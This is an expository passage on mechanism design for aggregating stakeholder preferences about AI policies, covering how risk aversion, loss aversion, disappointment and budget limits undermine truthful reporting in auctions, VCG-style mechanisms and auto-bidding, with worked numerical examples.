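Companies that can't check labels against the truth can pay labelers according to how their answers correlate with those of others, a method known as peer prediction. The usual proofs show that honesty gives the highest average score. But if a company pays a bonus only above a certain score, a labeler may prefer a strategy with a lower average and a better chance of the bonus. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) propose a stronger standard, that for every possible threshold, honesty should give at least as good a chance of scoring above it as any other strategy. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whatever their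 attitude to risk. Zhang and colleagues found that no existing peer-prediction mechanism meets this standard without strong assumptions. They designed one that does when each labeler's information takes one of two values, as in a simple comparison of two replies.

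## Risk aversion and loss aversion

People are risk averse if they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. Economists usually model this with a utility function in which each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. A risk-averse stakeholder maximises average utility instead of average money.

Risk aversion doesn't affect honesty in the pivotal mechanism if stakeholders know their own values. Honesty is best for a stakeholder whatever the others report, so its attitude to risk doesn't matter as long as it prefers more money to less. The same argument applies to second-price auctions.

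The argument requires that the rule not involve chance and that stakeholders know what each outcome is worth to them. Several mechanisms proposed for language models fail the first condition, and many real stakeholders would fail the second.

### Higher bids in first-price auctions

Revenue equivalence fails even when both conditions hold. Suppose Alice and Bob again have values between 0 and 1, but each now has utility equal to the square root of their profit. If Bob bids two thirds of his value, Alice wins with probability 3x/2 if she bids x. If her value is a, her expected utility is (3x/2)√(a − x), which is largest at x = 2a/3. So in equilibrium both bid two thirds of their values, whereas risk-neutral bidders would bid half. The higher value averages 2/3, so the seller's revenue in the first-price auction rises from 1/3 to 4/9. In the second-price auction both still bid their values,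 and revenue stays at 1/3.

Alice bids more because a higher bid works like insurance. With a value of 0.9, she could bid 0.45 and have a 67.5% chance of a 0.45 profit. She prefers to bid 0.6, which lowers the profit to 0.3 but raises her chance of winning to 90%.

Che and Gale (2006) proved in *Revenue Comparisons for Auctions When Bidders Have Arbitrary Types* that first-price auctions raise more revenue than second-price auctions when bidders are risk-averse, even if the bidders differ in their attitudes to risk as well as their values.

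Bayesian incentive compatibility fails along with revenue equivalence. In the earlier auction, Alice and Bob report their values and the auctioneer enters half of each report as a bid. If Alice has square-root utility and a value of 0.6, she wants a bid of 0.4, so she reports 0.8.

Risk aversion can also make the outcome less efficient. *Price of Anarchy for Mechanisms with Risk-Averse Agents* (Kesselheim and Kodric, 2018) points out that VCG remains incentive compatible but maximises total value, which no longer equals total welfare. Under the paper's way of scaling utilities, VCG still achieves at least half of the best possible welfare. In all-pay auctions, the loss of welfare can be arbitrarily large with as few as three bidders, because the bidder with by far the highest value may stay out to avoid the risk of paying for nothing.

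### When the mechanism draws a reply at random

MOSAIC, the advertising auction that draws its reply at random, resembles an all-pay auction in charging advertisers whether or not they like the result.

A simpler mechanism of the same kind shows what goes wrong. A stakeholder reports a number b between 0 and 1 for how much it values its preferred reply over the alternative. The model gives the preferred reply with probability b, and the stakeholder pays b²/2 whichever reply the model gives. If the true value is 0.8, its average payoff is 0.8b − b²/2, which peaks at 0.32 when b = 0.8, so the mechanism is truthful in expectation.

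Now suppose that losses count double for this stakeholder. An honest report costs 0.32. It leads to a gain of 0.48 with probability 0.8 and a loss of 0.32 with probability 0.2, so the stakeholder's average utility is

0.8 × 0.48 − 0.2 × 2 × 0.32 = 0.256.

Reporting 1 costs 0.5 but guarantees the preferred reply, for a sure gain of 0.30. The stakeholder therefore exaggerates to buy certainty.

Stakeholders with weaker preferences err in the other direction. Certainty is too expensive for them, so they report less than their true value to reduce the amount they could lose. If losses count twice as much as gains, true values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 lead to reports of about 0.11, 0.25 and 0.46, while any value above 0.625 leads to a report of 1. A developer who took these reports at face value would think stakeholders were much more polarised than they are.

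The size of the problem depends on how strongly people dislike losses. If losses count only 1.2 times as much as gains, the stakeholder with a value of 0.8 does best by reporting about 0.85, but gains less than 0.001 by doing so. Researchers also disagree about whether loss aversion is a general human tendency. David Gal and Derek Rucker, whose work Collins discusses in *The case against loss aversion*, think it isn't. Gal argues, for example, that price increases don't affect consumers' behaviour more than price cuts do.

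The size of the stakes also matters, but only for some kinds of risk aversion. *Optimal Auctions* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. If a person's utility function is smooth, the amount they would pay to avoid a gamble shrinks with the square of the stakes. Dividing the stakes by 100 divides this amount by roughly 10,000, so they are almost risk neutral about small sums. If they are loss averse, their utility function has a kink at zero, and the amount shrinks only in proportion to the stakes. The loss-averse stakeholder in the example would therefore exaggerate just as much if every sum were 100 times smaller.

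Repetition reduces the incentive to misreport if stakeholders care about their total gain. An advertiser that reported honestly in 10,000 independent auctions like this one would gain 3,200 on average, with a standard deviation of 32, so it would have practically no chance of an overall loss. An advertising manager who feels each loss separately would still misreport, as would a stakeholder who faces a single important draw.

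### Insuring stakeholders against the draw

Dughmi and Peres (2018), in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*, found a general repair. They imagine a risk-neutral bank that takes over each participant's gamble and pays its average value instead. The mechanism can play the part of the bank by changing the payments. After the draw, each participant pays

the reported value of the outcome drawn − the expected payoff under the original charges, calculated from the reports.

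In the example, an honest report of 0.8 has an expected payoff of 0.32. If the model gives the preferred reply, the stakeholder pays 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48. If it gives the other reply, the payment is 0 − 0.32 = −0.32, so the stakeholder receives 0.32. Either way, the stakeholder ends up 0.32 better off. Reporting 1 still yields 0.30, so the stakeholder no longer gains by exaggerating.

The proof that this works for every risk-averse participant takes four steps:

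1. For any given report, the new charge has the same average as the old one. Honest and dishonest reports therefore have the same average payoffs as before.
2. The original mechanism was truthful in expectation, so the average payoff from honesty, H, is at least as high as the average payoff from any lie, L.
3. An honest participant now receives H for certain. If u is the participant's utility function, honesty yields u(H), which is at least u(L).
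4. A lie may still leave the participant with a gamble whose average is L. Someone who is risk averse values this gamble at no more than u(L), a fact known as Jensen's inequality.

The mechanism does not use u, so nobody has to report their attitude to risk. The rule for choosing outcomes and the developer's average revenue stay the same.

Dughmi and Peres prove a similar result for Bayesian mechanisms, where the risk comes from other participants' types. In the half-bid auction, Alice wins with probability 0.8 if her value is 0.8, and her average payment is 0.32. The repaired auction would therefore charge her 0.48 if she won and pay her 0.32 if she lost. She would report honestly, but the seller would again raise 1/3, instead of the 4/9 it could raise from square-root bidders in an ordinary first-price auction.

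Insurance can even make honesty strictly better than lying, because only liars face a gamble. Gershkov and colleagues calculate how much freedom this gives an auctioneer when bidders have first-order risk aversion, which doesn't fade quickly at small stakes. Suppose bidders value a chance p of winning 1 at only p². If a bidder who wins half the time were risk-neutral, the payoff from honesty would have to rise by exactly 0.5 for each unit increase in how much they value the item. With these risk-averse bidders and full insurance, any rate between 0.25 and 0.75 works. The seller can use that freedom to charge more, and Gershkov and colleagues show that the most profitable auction for such bidders fully insures them.

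### What the insurance requires

The mechanism has to calculate each participant's expected payoff, which isn't always possible, because some randomised mechanisms can draw an outcome from the right distribution but can't compute the distribution itself. Dughmi and Peres show that estimating the payoff from samples doesn't generally solve this. A small error in money can be a large error in utility for someone with little to gain, so the estimate has to be accurate in percentage terms.

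MOSAIC passes this test because it chooses from a finite list of candidate replies and knows the probability of each. Soumalias and colleagues give an exact formula for an advertiser's expected payoff. Let πⱼ be the probability that the mechanism would choose candidate j without the advertiser, rⱼ the advertiser's reward for that candidate, and τ the weight on staying close to the platform's usual model. The expected payoff is

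τ log Σⱼ πⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ).

With 20 candidates, this is a sum of 20 terms. The earlier advertiser values a mention at 1 and appears in one of two equally likely candidates, so for that advertiser it comes to log(0.5e + 0.5), or 0.62. Instead of a fixed charge of 0.11, the advertiser would pay 0.38 if mentioned and receive 0.62 if not.

This insures the advertiser only against the draw from the list. The list is also random, so an advertiser may still get an unlucky one. That risk may deter a risk-averse advertiser from taking part, but it doesn't affect honest scoring.

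Fine-tuning is harder to insure. The groups in Sun and colleagues' paper value a language model by the average reward of its replies. No one can list all the replies a model might give, so the provider would have to estimate these averages, and it would also have to settle up with every group after each reply. The insurance is hardly worth providing to groups that care about ordinary replies, because good and bad luck average out over thousands of conversations. A hospital worried about one rare, disastrous reply would benefit most, but the hospital's expected payoff is among the hardest to estimate from samples.

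Payments in both directions are a second difficulty. Dughmi and Peres acknowledge that such payments may be unnatural or impractical in an auction, and an advertising platform might well refuse to pay companies for not appearing. The payments don't attract impostors who want to make money. Someone with no interest in the preferred reply who reported 0.8 would pay 0.48 four times out of five and receive 0.32 the rest of the time, losing 0.32 on average. But the larger charge for a successful draw can exceed a stakeholder's budget. The developer also has a financial stake in the result, since it collects 0.48 after one reply and pays out 0.32 after the other, so stakeholders would need a way to check that the draw was fair.

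The most serious limitation for AI alignment is that the proof assumes that replies and money are interchangeable. A poison centre that expects direct answers to cause deaths may not think a payment makes up for those deaths.

In such cases, insurance can give an honest stakeholder a reason to misreport. Suppose a stakeholder gets 0.8 units of satisfaction from its preferred reply, gains one unit for each unit of money it receives, and loses two for each unit it pays. The most it would pay for the reply is 0.4. Under the original fixed charge, a report of b gives it an average utility of 0.8b − b², which is largest at b = 0.4, so it reports its maximum price honestly. Under the insured charges, it pays b − b²/2 with the preferred reply and receives b²/2 without it. Its average utility becomes 0.8b − 1.5b² + 0.5b³, and its best report falls to about 0.32.

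Dughmi and Peres also question the purpose of their repair. A developer who chooses outcomes by adding up values has already assumed that people are risk neutral. If they aren't, the developer may get honest reports and then use them to maximise the wrong total. The repair is more useful when the developer has an independent reason to keep the outcome rule.

### Drawing a price instead

Some mechanisms can avoid the problem without insurance. In the example, the developer could draw a price at random between 0 and 1. If the stakeholder's report is at least as high as the price, the model gives the preferred reply and the stakeholder pays the price. Otherwise, the model gives the other reply and the stakeholder pays nothing. A report of 0.8 still leads to the preferred reply 80% of the time and an average payment of 0.32. But honesty is now best for every price the developer might draw, and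 an honest stakeholder never loses money.

This makes the mechanism universally truthful. *Truthfulness with Value-Maximizing Bidders* (2016) notes that such mechanisms remain incentive compatible for risk-averse bidders. Dughmi and Peres object that universal truthfulness is stricter than necessary for this purpose. In some problems, no fast universally truthful mechanism can match the welfare of one that is only truthful in expectation.

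MOSAIC's outcome rule avoids this obstacle. Its probabilities follow a softmax, and a standard way to sample from a softmax is to add noise. The platform draws a random bonus for each candidate from a Gumbel distribution scaled by τ, adds it to the advertisers' rewards and the platform's own term for that candidate, and picks the candidate with the highest total. This gives exactly the same probabilities as MOSAIC. Reports can't change the bonuses once they are drawn, so with ordinary VCG payments, advertisers do best by reporting honestly whatever the draw.

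In the two-candidate case, the advertiser would get a free mention half the time, because the bonuses alone would favour the reply that mentions it. In another 23% of cases, its report would change the decision, and it would pay about 0.48 on average. In the remaining 27%, it would get no mention and pay nothing. The average charge is still 0.11. An advertiser with no negative rewards could never have a payoff below zero, and the platform would never have to pay an advertiser. MOSAIC's dependence on risk neutrality therefore comes from the choice of payments and is fairly easy to remove.

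### Policies with uncertain consequences

Stakeholders often don't know what an outcome is worth to them. When the patients' association reports 30 for direct answers, it is putting a single number on a gamble whose possible consequences range from better treatment to accidental overdoses.

Edi Karni and Zvi Safra analysed this case, defining a ticket's value as the price at which a bidder is indifferent between buying it and doing nothing. Bidders who maximise expected utility should still bid this value in a second-price auction, however risk averse they are. *Dynamic Consistency, Revelations in Auctions and the Structure of Preferences* (Karni and Safra, 1989) proved the converse, so bidding one's value is equivalent to maximising expected utility.

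To see how other preferences cause trouble, suppose a bidder is pessimistic about chances and treats a probability p of doing better than some amount as if it were p². A ticket with a 50% chance of paying 100 is worth 25 to this bidder. There is one rival, who is equally likely to bid 20 or some very large amount. A bid of 25 therefore has a 1/2 chance of changing nothing, a 1/4 chance of a profit of 80 and a 1/4 chance of a loss of 20. The bidder values this combination at

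−20 + 20 × (3/4)² + 80 × (1/4)² = −3.75.

This bidder does better by bidding below 20 and getting nothing. If the rival's lower bid could be some other amount, the bidder would want to win only at prices up to 12.5, half of what the ticket is worth to them. The chance of losing the auction lowers the overall chance of winning the prize, and this bidder discounts small chances heavily. If the object were worth exactly 25, the problem wouldn't arise, because winning at 20 would bring a certain profit.

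Ascending auctions do somewhat better. *Ascending Bid Auctions with Behaviorally Consistent Bidders* (Karni and Safra, 1988) considers bidders who foresee their own later choices. Staying in until the price reaches the ticket's value is optimal for them if their preferences satisfy "betweenness", meaning that a mixture of two lotteries always ranks between the two. This is a weaker requirement than expected utility, and it means that the ascending and second-price auctions are no longer equivalent. The sealed first-price auction and the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it, also stop being equivalent for a similar reason (Nakajima, 2011).

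Even when stakeholders maximize expected utility, their honest reports can be hard to interpret. *Precautionary Bidding in Auctions* (Eső and White, 2001) studies bidders who become less risk averse as they get richer. When the object's value becomes riskier, these bidders lower their bids by more than the risk premium, the amount they would give up to avoid the risk. An AI developer might likewise receive a low report from a stakeholder who cares a lot about a policy but is very unsure of its effects.

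Some stakeholders can't attach probabilities to the consequences. *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2015) analyses auctions of identical goods in which bidders have this kind of uncertainty about their own values. The Vickrey mechanism, a multi-unit version of the second-price auction, then no longer has a dominant strategy, so it loses its formal guarantee of honesty. Every mechanism that does have a dominant strategy performs badly. But if bidders avoid strategies that are clearly worse than others, the Vickrey mechanism's worst-case welfare is still close to the best that any mechanism could guarantee.

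### Avoiding disappointment

So far, a loss has meant ending up with less than zero. People may instead compare what they get with what they expected. If so, they can have a reason to misreport even in a strategyproof mechanism with known values and no random draw.

Most research on this concerns school admissions. In deferred acceptance, a widely used procedure, students rank schools, and schools provisionally accept applicants but drop them if others with higher priority apply. Students can never get a better place by misreporting their preferences, yet many rank a safe local school above a popular one they would rather attend.

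Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, explain this as a way of managing expectations. In their model, a student compares the school she gets with every school she might have got, given the list she submitted. Suppose a unit of gain relative to expectations adds 1 to her utility and a unit of loss subtracts 2.5. The local school is worth 0.8 and is certain to accept her, while the popular school is worth 1 and would accept her with probability 10%.

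If she ranks the popular school first, her place is worth 0.82 on average. But she also compares the result with what she expected. She has a 9% chance of getting the popular school after partly expecting the local one, and an equal chance of the reverse. Since the two schools differ by 0.2, these comparisons change her utility by 0.09 × 0.2 × (1 − 2.5) = −0.027. Her total is 0.793, less than the 0.8 she gets by ranking the local school first and expecting to get it.

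With these numbers, she misreports if her chance at the popular school is below one third. This fits the evidence, reviewed by Meisner and von Wangenheim, that students with poor prospects misreport most often. But misreporting here requires fairly strong loss aversion. If losses subtracted only 2, she would never gain by misreporting.

The theory also predicts which false lists students will submit. Schools that a student truly prefers to the one she lists first must appear in reverse order of preference, and schools she likes less than that one must appear in their true order. A student whose true ranking is A, B, C, D might submit C, B, A, D, but not C, A, B, D. Meisner and von Wangenheim report that the most common deviations in Li's laboratory data fit this pattern. Li had attributed such deviations to the difficulty of recognising the best strategy, and Meisner and von Wangenheim think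 both explanations are partly right.

Two other studies support the role of expectations. *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin, 2022) reanalysed data from experiments in which participants took turns, in random order, choosing from whatever was left. A model with loss aversion, at levels that also explain common risk aversion elsewhere, fitted the choices better than one without it. *Deferred Acceptance with News Utility* (Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues) then tested the theory directly by giving 500 participants ten simulated admission problems each, under one of four versions of deferred acceptance. The standard model predicts the same behaviour in all four versions, but participants behaved differently across them, as the loss-aversion model predicts.

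Disappointment may be only part of the explanation. *Modeling reputation-based behavioral biases in school choice* (2024) proposes that students fear rejection itself, separately from caring about which school they attend.

The same reasoning applies to the pivotal mechanism. Suppose the patients' association expects a 20% chance that it can get direct answers by paying 20, for a net gain of 10, and an 80% chance that the price will be more than 30. Reporting honestly is then worth 2 on average. If the association dislikes disappointment as much as the student does, the comparisons lower that value by 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 × 1.5 = 2.4, so it would rather report 0 and expect nothing. The developer would then conclude that the association didn't care, when it had reported 0 to avoid disappointment. Meisner and von Wangenheim find a similar unfairness in school choice, where less loss-averse or more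 confident students take places from others with higher priority.

Insurance works here too, provided that the association judges its overall payoff rather than money and outcomes separately. The last step of Dughmi and Peres's proof requires only that people like a sure amount at least as much as a gamble with the same average, as people who dislike disappointment do. The developer could guarantee the association its average gain of 2 by charging it 28 for direct answers and paying it 2 otherwise. But this risk comes from the other stakeholders' reports, so the developer would need to know how likely different reports were. Honesty would then be best only on average, and only if the others were honest too, so the mechanism would no longer be strategyproof.

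## Budget limits

Quasi-linear utility assumes that a stakeholder can pay any charge that is worth paying, but real stakeholders often can't. Economists usually model a budget as a hard limit, so a stakeholder's utility is its value minus its payment if the payment is within the limit, and negative infinity otherwise. In the pivotal mechanism with two options, a stakeholder on a tight budget should no longer report its true value, but it still has a best report that doesn't depend on what the others do. With three options, it may have no such report.

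### Two options

In the running example, direct answers are worth 30 to the patients' association, 20 to the clinic and −40 to the poison centre, and the association pays 20 if the decision is yes. Suppose the association has only 12.

Suppose a stakeholder values a yes decision at 30 but can pay at most 12, and the other two stakeholders report 20 and −40. If it reports 30, the decision is yes and it owes 20, which it can't pay. Reporting 12 is a dominant strategy because, whatever the others report, it wins a yes whenever the price is below 12 and avoids every higher price. But the reports then add up to 12 + 20 − 40 = −8, so the assistant refers users to a pharmacist even though the true values add up to 10. The poison centre, which reported −40, pays 32 for changing the decision.

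The developer could ask each participant for its value and budget separately and use whichever is lower. *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (Dobzinski and Paes Leme, 2013) shows that VCG with values capped at budgets is strategyproof when each participant either gets what it wants or doesn't, as in a yes-or-no decision. The association can then state both numbers honestly, but the decision is still no. The capped mechanism maximises liquid welfare, which counts each participant's value only up to its budget. Liquid welfare is 32 for a yes and 40 for a no, so referral is the right answer by that measure.

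### Three options

Suppose the assistant can refer users, answer with a warning or answer directly. A hospital with a budget of 12 values these options at 0, 30 and 42. The hospital's charge for each option is the highest total the other stakeholders could get minus their total for that option. The table shows two sets of reports the others might make.

| | Refer | Answer with a warning | Answer directly |
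|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's value | 0 | 30 | 42 |
| Others' total, first case | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Hospital's charge, first case | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Others' total, second case | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Hospital's charge, second case | 0 | 0 | 11 |

In the first case, an honest report gives totals of 20, 45 and 47, so direct answers win and the hospital owes 15, which it can't pay. The best option it can afford is the warning, for a gain of 30 − 5 = 25. The warning wins over direct answers only if the hospital's reported value for the warning plus 15 exceeds its reported value for direct answers plus 5, so the hospital must report valuing direct answers less than 10 above the warning.

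In the second case, the hospital can afford everything. The warning is free and leaves it with 30, while direct answers leave it with 42 − 11 = 31. The hospital must report a gap of more than 11 to get direct answers.

No report satisfies both conditions, so the hospital has to guess what the others will report. Capping doesn't remove the need to guess here. A report of 0, 12 and 12 never leads to a charge above 12, but in the second case it results in the warning and leaves the hospital 1 worse off. If the others' totals were 11, 11 and 10, answering directly would lead to a charge of only 1, and the capped report would leave the hospital 11 worse off.

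Fine-tuning a language model means choosing among a vast number of possible models, so the VCG-style charges that Sun and colleagues proposed for it guarantee honesty only if every group can pay whatever it might owe.

### Auction revenue

Budgets also break revenue equivalence. Suppose Alice and Bob, whose values are again equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each have 0.5 to spend, and the auctioneer accepts no higher bid. In the first-price auction they bid half their values, which is never more than 0.5, so the seller still collects 1/3 on average. In the second-price auction they bid their full values, but anyone with a value above 0.5 can bid only 0.5, so average revenue falls to 7/24, or about 0.29. A quarter of the time both bid 0.5 and a coin toss decides, so the bidder with the lower value wins one auction in eight.

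Che and Gale (1998), in *Standard Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders*, found the same pattern more generally. When bidders have absolute spending limits, first-price auctions bring higher revenue and social surplus than second-price auctions, and the revenue advantage remains if bidders can borrow. Budget limits therefore hurt the second-price auction, which has the dominant strategy, more than the first-price auction. Che and Gale's 2006 theorem also covers risk aversion and lets bidders differ in their cash, credit limits and the interest they pay.

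### The clinching auction

When bidders have budgets, a designer can't simply aim for the highest total value. Dobzinski and Paes Leme give a well-known result that, with n bidders, no strategyproof auction that protects honest bidders from losses can guarantee more than 1/n of the best possible total. This holds even if the auctioneer knows the budgets and they are all equal. Giving the item to a random bidder for free achieves the same guarantee. The limit arises because payments can't separate a bidder who values the item at a thousand from one who values it at a million when neither can offer more than their budget.

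*Multi-unit auctions with budget limits* (Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan, 2012) aims instead for Pareto optimality, meaning that no change could make one participant better off without making another worse off. It considers the sale of identical units, such as advertising slots. In this setting, an outcome is Pareto optimal if the auction sells every unit and no winner could profitably resell one to a bidder who values it more and can still afford it.

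They adapt an auction by Ausubel, now known as the adaptive clinching auction:

1. The price per unit rises from zero.
2. At each price, a bidder demands as many units as its remaining budget can buy, or none once the price reaches its value.
3. When the other bidders together demand fewer units than remain, the bidder "clinches" the difference at the current price.
4. The auctioneer subtracts the payment from that bidder's budget, which may reduce its demand, and the price goes on rising until the units run out.

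Suppose two units are for sale, Alice has a budget of 10 and Bob has 14, and each values a unit at 100. Until the price reaches 5, Alice demands both units. Just above 5 she can afford only one, so Bob clinches the other for 5 and has 9 left. Bob can't bid above 9, so Alice gets the last unit for 9.

Neither bidder can gain by misreporting their value. The reported value only determines when a bidder drops out, and a bidder wants to clinch every unit it can below its true value and none above. But if Alice can misreport her budget, she gains by overstating it. If she claims to have 11, she demands both units until the price reaches 5.5. Bob then pays 5.5 for his unit and has 8.5 left, so Alice gets hers for 8.5. She saves 0.5 and never needs the extra money she claimed to have.

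Dobzinski and colleagues prove that, when budgets are public, the clinching auction is the only deterministic auction that is both strategyproof and Pareto optimal. The result requires that honest bidders never lose by taking part and that the auctioneer doesn't pay out money overall. It covers only two bidders with different values, and it holds for almost all pairs of budgets. A parallel result covers two bidders with equal budgets bidding for an infinitely divisible good, provided the rules treat both bidders alike.

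No deterministic auction meets these requirements when budgets are private and there is more than one unit, however many bidders there are. An auction that worked for private budgets would also work for public ones, so with two bidders it would have to be the clinching auction, which fails when budgets are private, as Alice's lie shows. An auction for three or more bidders can't work either, because the auctioneer could then make it work for two by adding dummy bidders with no money.

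The theorems hold only under certain conditions. With a single unit, a second-price auction on capped values works even if budgets are private. If the auctioneer is willing to lose money, it can pay losing bidders enough to make the limits irrelevant. The theorems also concern goods that go to one bidder and not another, whereas the same AI policy applies to all stakeholders. The theorems therefore don't directly rule out a good mechanism for the hospital's choice.

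Still, results for richer preferences are discouraging. *Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets* (Fiat, Leonardi and colleagues, 2018) extends clinching to auctions of different items, where each bidder wants a certain set of items and values them equally. The auction is strategyproof and Pareto optimal if the budgets and these sets are public, but the paper proves that no such auction exists if bidders can misreport which items they want. When bidders put different values on different items, *Auctions with Heterogeneous Items and Budget Limits* (Dütting, Henzinger and Starnberger, 2012) finds that strategyproofness and Pareto optimality conflict even with public budgets and a randomised rule.

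### Deterring false budgets

Alice gained by overstating her budget. *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (Bhattacharya, Conitzer and colleagues, 2009) proves that bidders never gain by understating their budgets in a clinching auction for a divisible good. The auctioneer therefore only has to stop bidders from overstating them, and the paper suggests two ways to do this.

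An auctioneer can deter bidders from overstating their budgets by demanding proof of funds, such as a bank statement, or by charging at random. If a bidder reports a budget B and owes P, the auctioneer charges all of B with probability P/B and otherwise charges nothing, so the average charge is still P. Suppose Alice has a budget of 10. If she reports 10 and owes 9, she pays 10 with probability 90%. If she reports 11 and owes 8.5, she has a 77% chance of being charged 11, which she can't pay.

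With random charging for a divisible good, bidders do best on average by reporting both their values and their budgets truthfully, and the outcome is Pareto optimal for every random draw. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because it covers only deterministic mechanisms. Bhattacharya and colleagues extend the method to indivisible units by using each bidder's share of the divisible good as its probability of winning all the units.

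Random charging exposes honest bidders to a gamble, and works only if exceeding the budget is a disaster. That may not be true of many organisations. Dobzinski and colleagues observe that advertisers' budgets often don't seem to reflect what the firm could really pay, and may exist for risk control or administrative convenience. A manager who could get another 1 from the finance department has little reason to fear a charge of 11. Proof of funds doesn't depend on how bad an overrun would be, but a bank statement shows what a company has, which may be far more than its budget.

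With indivisible units, bidders can also gain by understating their budgets. Bhattacharya and colleagues give an example with four units, each worth 3 to each of three bidders, whose budgets are 6, 5 and 4. If all three are honest, the first two bidders clinch a unit each at a price of 2, which leaves them with 4 and 3. Two units remain, and all three bidders can afford one at any price below 3. The price therefore rises to 3, the full value of a unit, so the third bidder gains nothing.

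If the third bidder reports a budget of 3 instead of 4, it stops demanding a second unit at a price of 1.5 instead of 2. The first bidder then clinches a unit at 5/3, and the second bidder has to pay 13/6. That leaves the second bidder with only 17/6, so it drops out just before the price reaches 3. The third bidder buys a unit for 17/6 and gains 1/6. Proof of funds can't prevent this, because bidders can show less money than they have.

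### Automated bidding

Most online advertisers no longer choose their own bids. They give a program called an auto-bidder a budget, or a target such as a maximum average cost per sale, and it bids for them in each auction. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026) cites industry data that over 70% of advertisers on platforms such as Google depend on these tools. These advertisers report a budget or target instead of a bid, and reporting it honestly isn't necessarily their best strategy in a second-price auction.

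*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) studies advertisers who maximize value within their limits. In its main example, two advertisers compete for four search queries in separate second-price auctions. The queries are worth 2.1, 40, 30 and 20 to the first advertiser and 1, 20, 25 and 100 to the second. The first advertiser has a budget of 20. If it reports that budget honestly, the auto-bidders can reach an equilibrium where it wins the first two queries, worth 42.1, and pays about 19. If it reports a budget of 10, the auto-bidders can reach an equilibrium where it wins the first three queries, worth 72.1, and pays 10.

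The auto-bidders respond to each other, so a change in one report can change every bid. When the first advertiser reports 10, its auto-bidder can bid its full values, while the rival's can bid only about a fifth of the rival's values. The rival still wins the fourth query for 20, but it can't afford to add the third, which would cost another 30.

Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that the same problem affects first-price auctions and any auction that is truthful for ordinary profit-maximising bidders, treats bidders alike and ignores the scale of the bids. First-price auctions do encourage honest reports if each auto-bidder has to multiply all its advertiser's values by the same number, but advertisers might then gain by splitting a campaign into several with different limits. The incentive to misreport is weaker when advertisers compete intensely for the same queries.

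Their test of honesty is strict, though, because it requires the worst equilibrium after an honest report to be at least as good as the best equilibrium after any false one. In the example, an honest report of 20 could also lead to an equilibrium in which the first advertiser wins three queries. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Liaw and Zhu, 2025) instead compares the worst equilibria after honest and false reports, as a cautious advertiser would, or the best equilibria after each. Second-price auctions pass both of these tests for advertisers with cost-per-sale targets. The proof covers only two advertisers if auto-bidders have to use a single multiplier, and the paper's theorems do not cover budgets.

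*Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Li and Tang, 2022) found that second-price auctions also produce unstable results and lose their main theoretical advantages when bidders have return targets. *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers an auction for one item in which bidders report both their value and their target. A bidder that values the item at 30 and insists on 2.5 of value for each unit it spends will pay at most 12. The paper shows that deterministic strategyproof auctions exist for such bidders, but that the results depend essentially on this maximum payment. Like the pivotal mechanism with the patients' association, these auctions treat the bidder much as if the item were worth only 12 to it.

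An auction can produce reasonable results even if bidders don't report honestly. Kroll and colleagues calculated how much liquid welfare various auctions guarantee when bidders with budgets adapt to each other, as learning programs do. Under standard assumptions, several simultaneous second-price auctions achieve at least half of the best possible liquid welfare if bidders don't overbid. The guarantee is about 46% for first-price auctions and a third for all-pay auctions. Typical results may be much better than these worst cases.

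### Wealth and influence

Liquid welfare gives more weight to people with more money. Dobzinski and Paes Leme defend this for advertising, where platforms want to attract bidders who can spend, but say it would be "morally repugnant" to allocate hospital beds that way. A medical assistant's policy on doses seems closer to hospital beds than to advertising.

The problem remains even if everyone can afford their charges. A unit of money usually matters less to someone who has more of it, so a wealthy poison centre that reports a loss of 40 may care less about the decision than a poor patients' association that reports a gain of 30.

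If the developer knows how wealthy stakeholders are, it can adjust for this by multiplying each stakeholder's report by a fixed weight and dividing their charge by the same weight. With a weight of 2.5, the association's report of 12 counts as 30, so the total is 10 and the decision is yes. The association's charge falls from 20 to 8, which it can afford. Honest reporting remains safe because the weight doesn't depend on anything the association says.

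If the developer has to ask stakeholders how wealthy they are, everyone has a reason to understate their wealth. *Optimal Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders* (Pai and Vohra, 2011) derives the most efficient and the most profitable auctions for a single item when budgets are private, and concludes that the seller should not subsidise bidders with low budgets.

Another proposal is to replace money with credits and give everyone the same number. For a single decision, this loses the information payments were supposed to provide. If each of the three stakeholders has 100 credits that can't be used for anything else, nobody has a reason to hold any back. The association and the clinic report 100, the poison centre reports −100, and the mechanism becomes a majority vote.

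Credits that stakeholders can spread over many decisions reveal how much they care, since spending on one leaves less for the others. But honesty is then no longer a dominant strategy, because a stakeholder's best report on one decision depends on what others will report on later ones. Suppose a stakeholder has 10 credits and cares somewhat more about the second of two decisions than the first. Winning the first takes 6 credits. If others' reports mean it needs 4 credits to win the second, it should win both, but if it needs 8, it should let the first one go.

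Stakeholders can also try to exhaust each other's credits. Suppose the association, the clinic and the poison centre report 30, 20 and −40 credits. The decision is yes, and the first two pay 20 and 10. If the poison centre reports −49 instead, the decision is still yes but the charges rise to 29 and 19. The poison centre would gain nothing from this if the charges were in real money, but with credits its opponents enter the next decision with 18 fewer to spend between them, much as Alice's false budget left Bob with less for the second unit.

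The number of credits matters too. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) describes auctions in which automated bidders use credits to compete for users' attention on behalf of content producers. When these bidders optimize only for short-term gains, their bids reflect producers' private values only for certain budget sizes. If credits are too plentiful, stakeholders can report the maximum on everything, and if they are too scarce, a stakeholder who cares strongly about several decisions can show it on only one or two.

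## Correlated preferences and shared information

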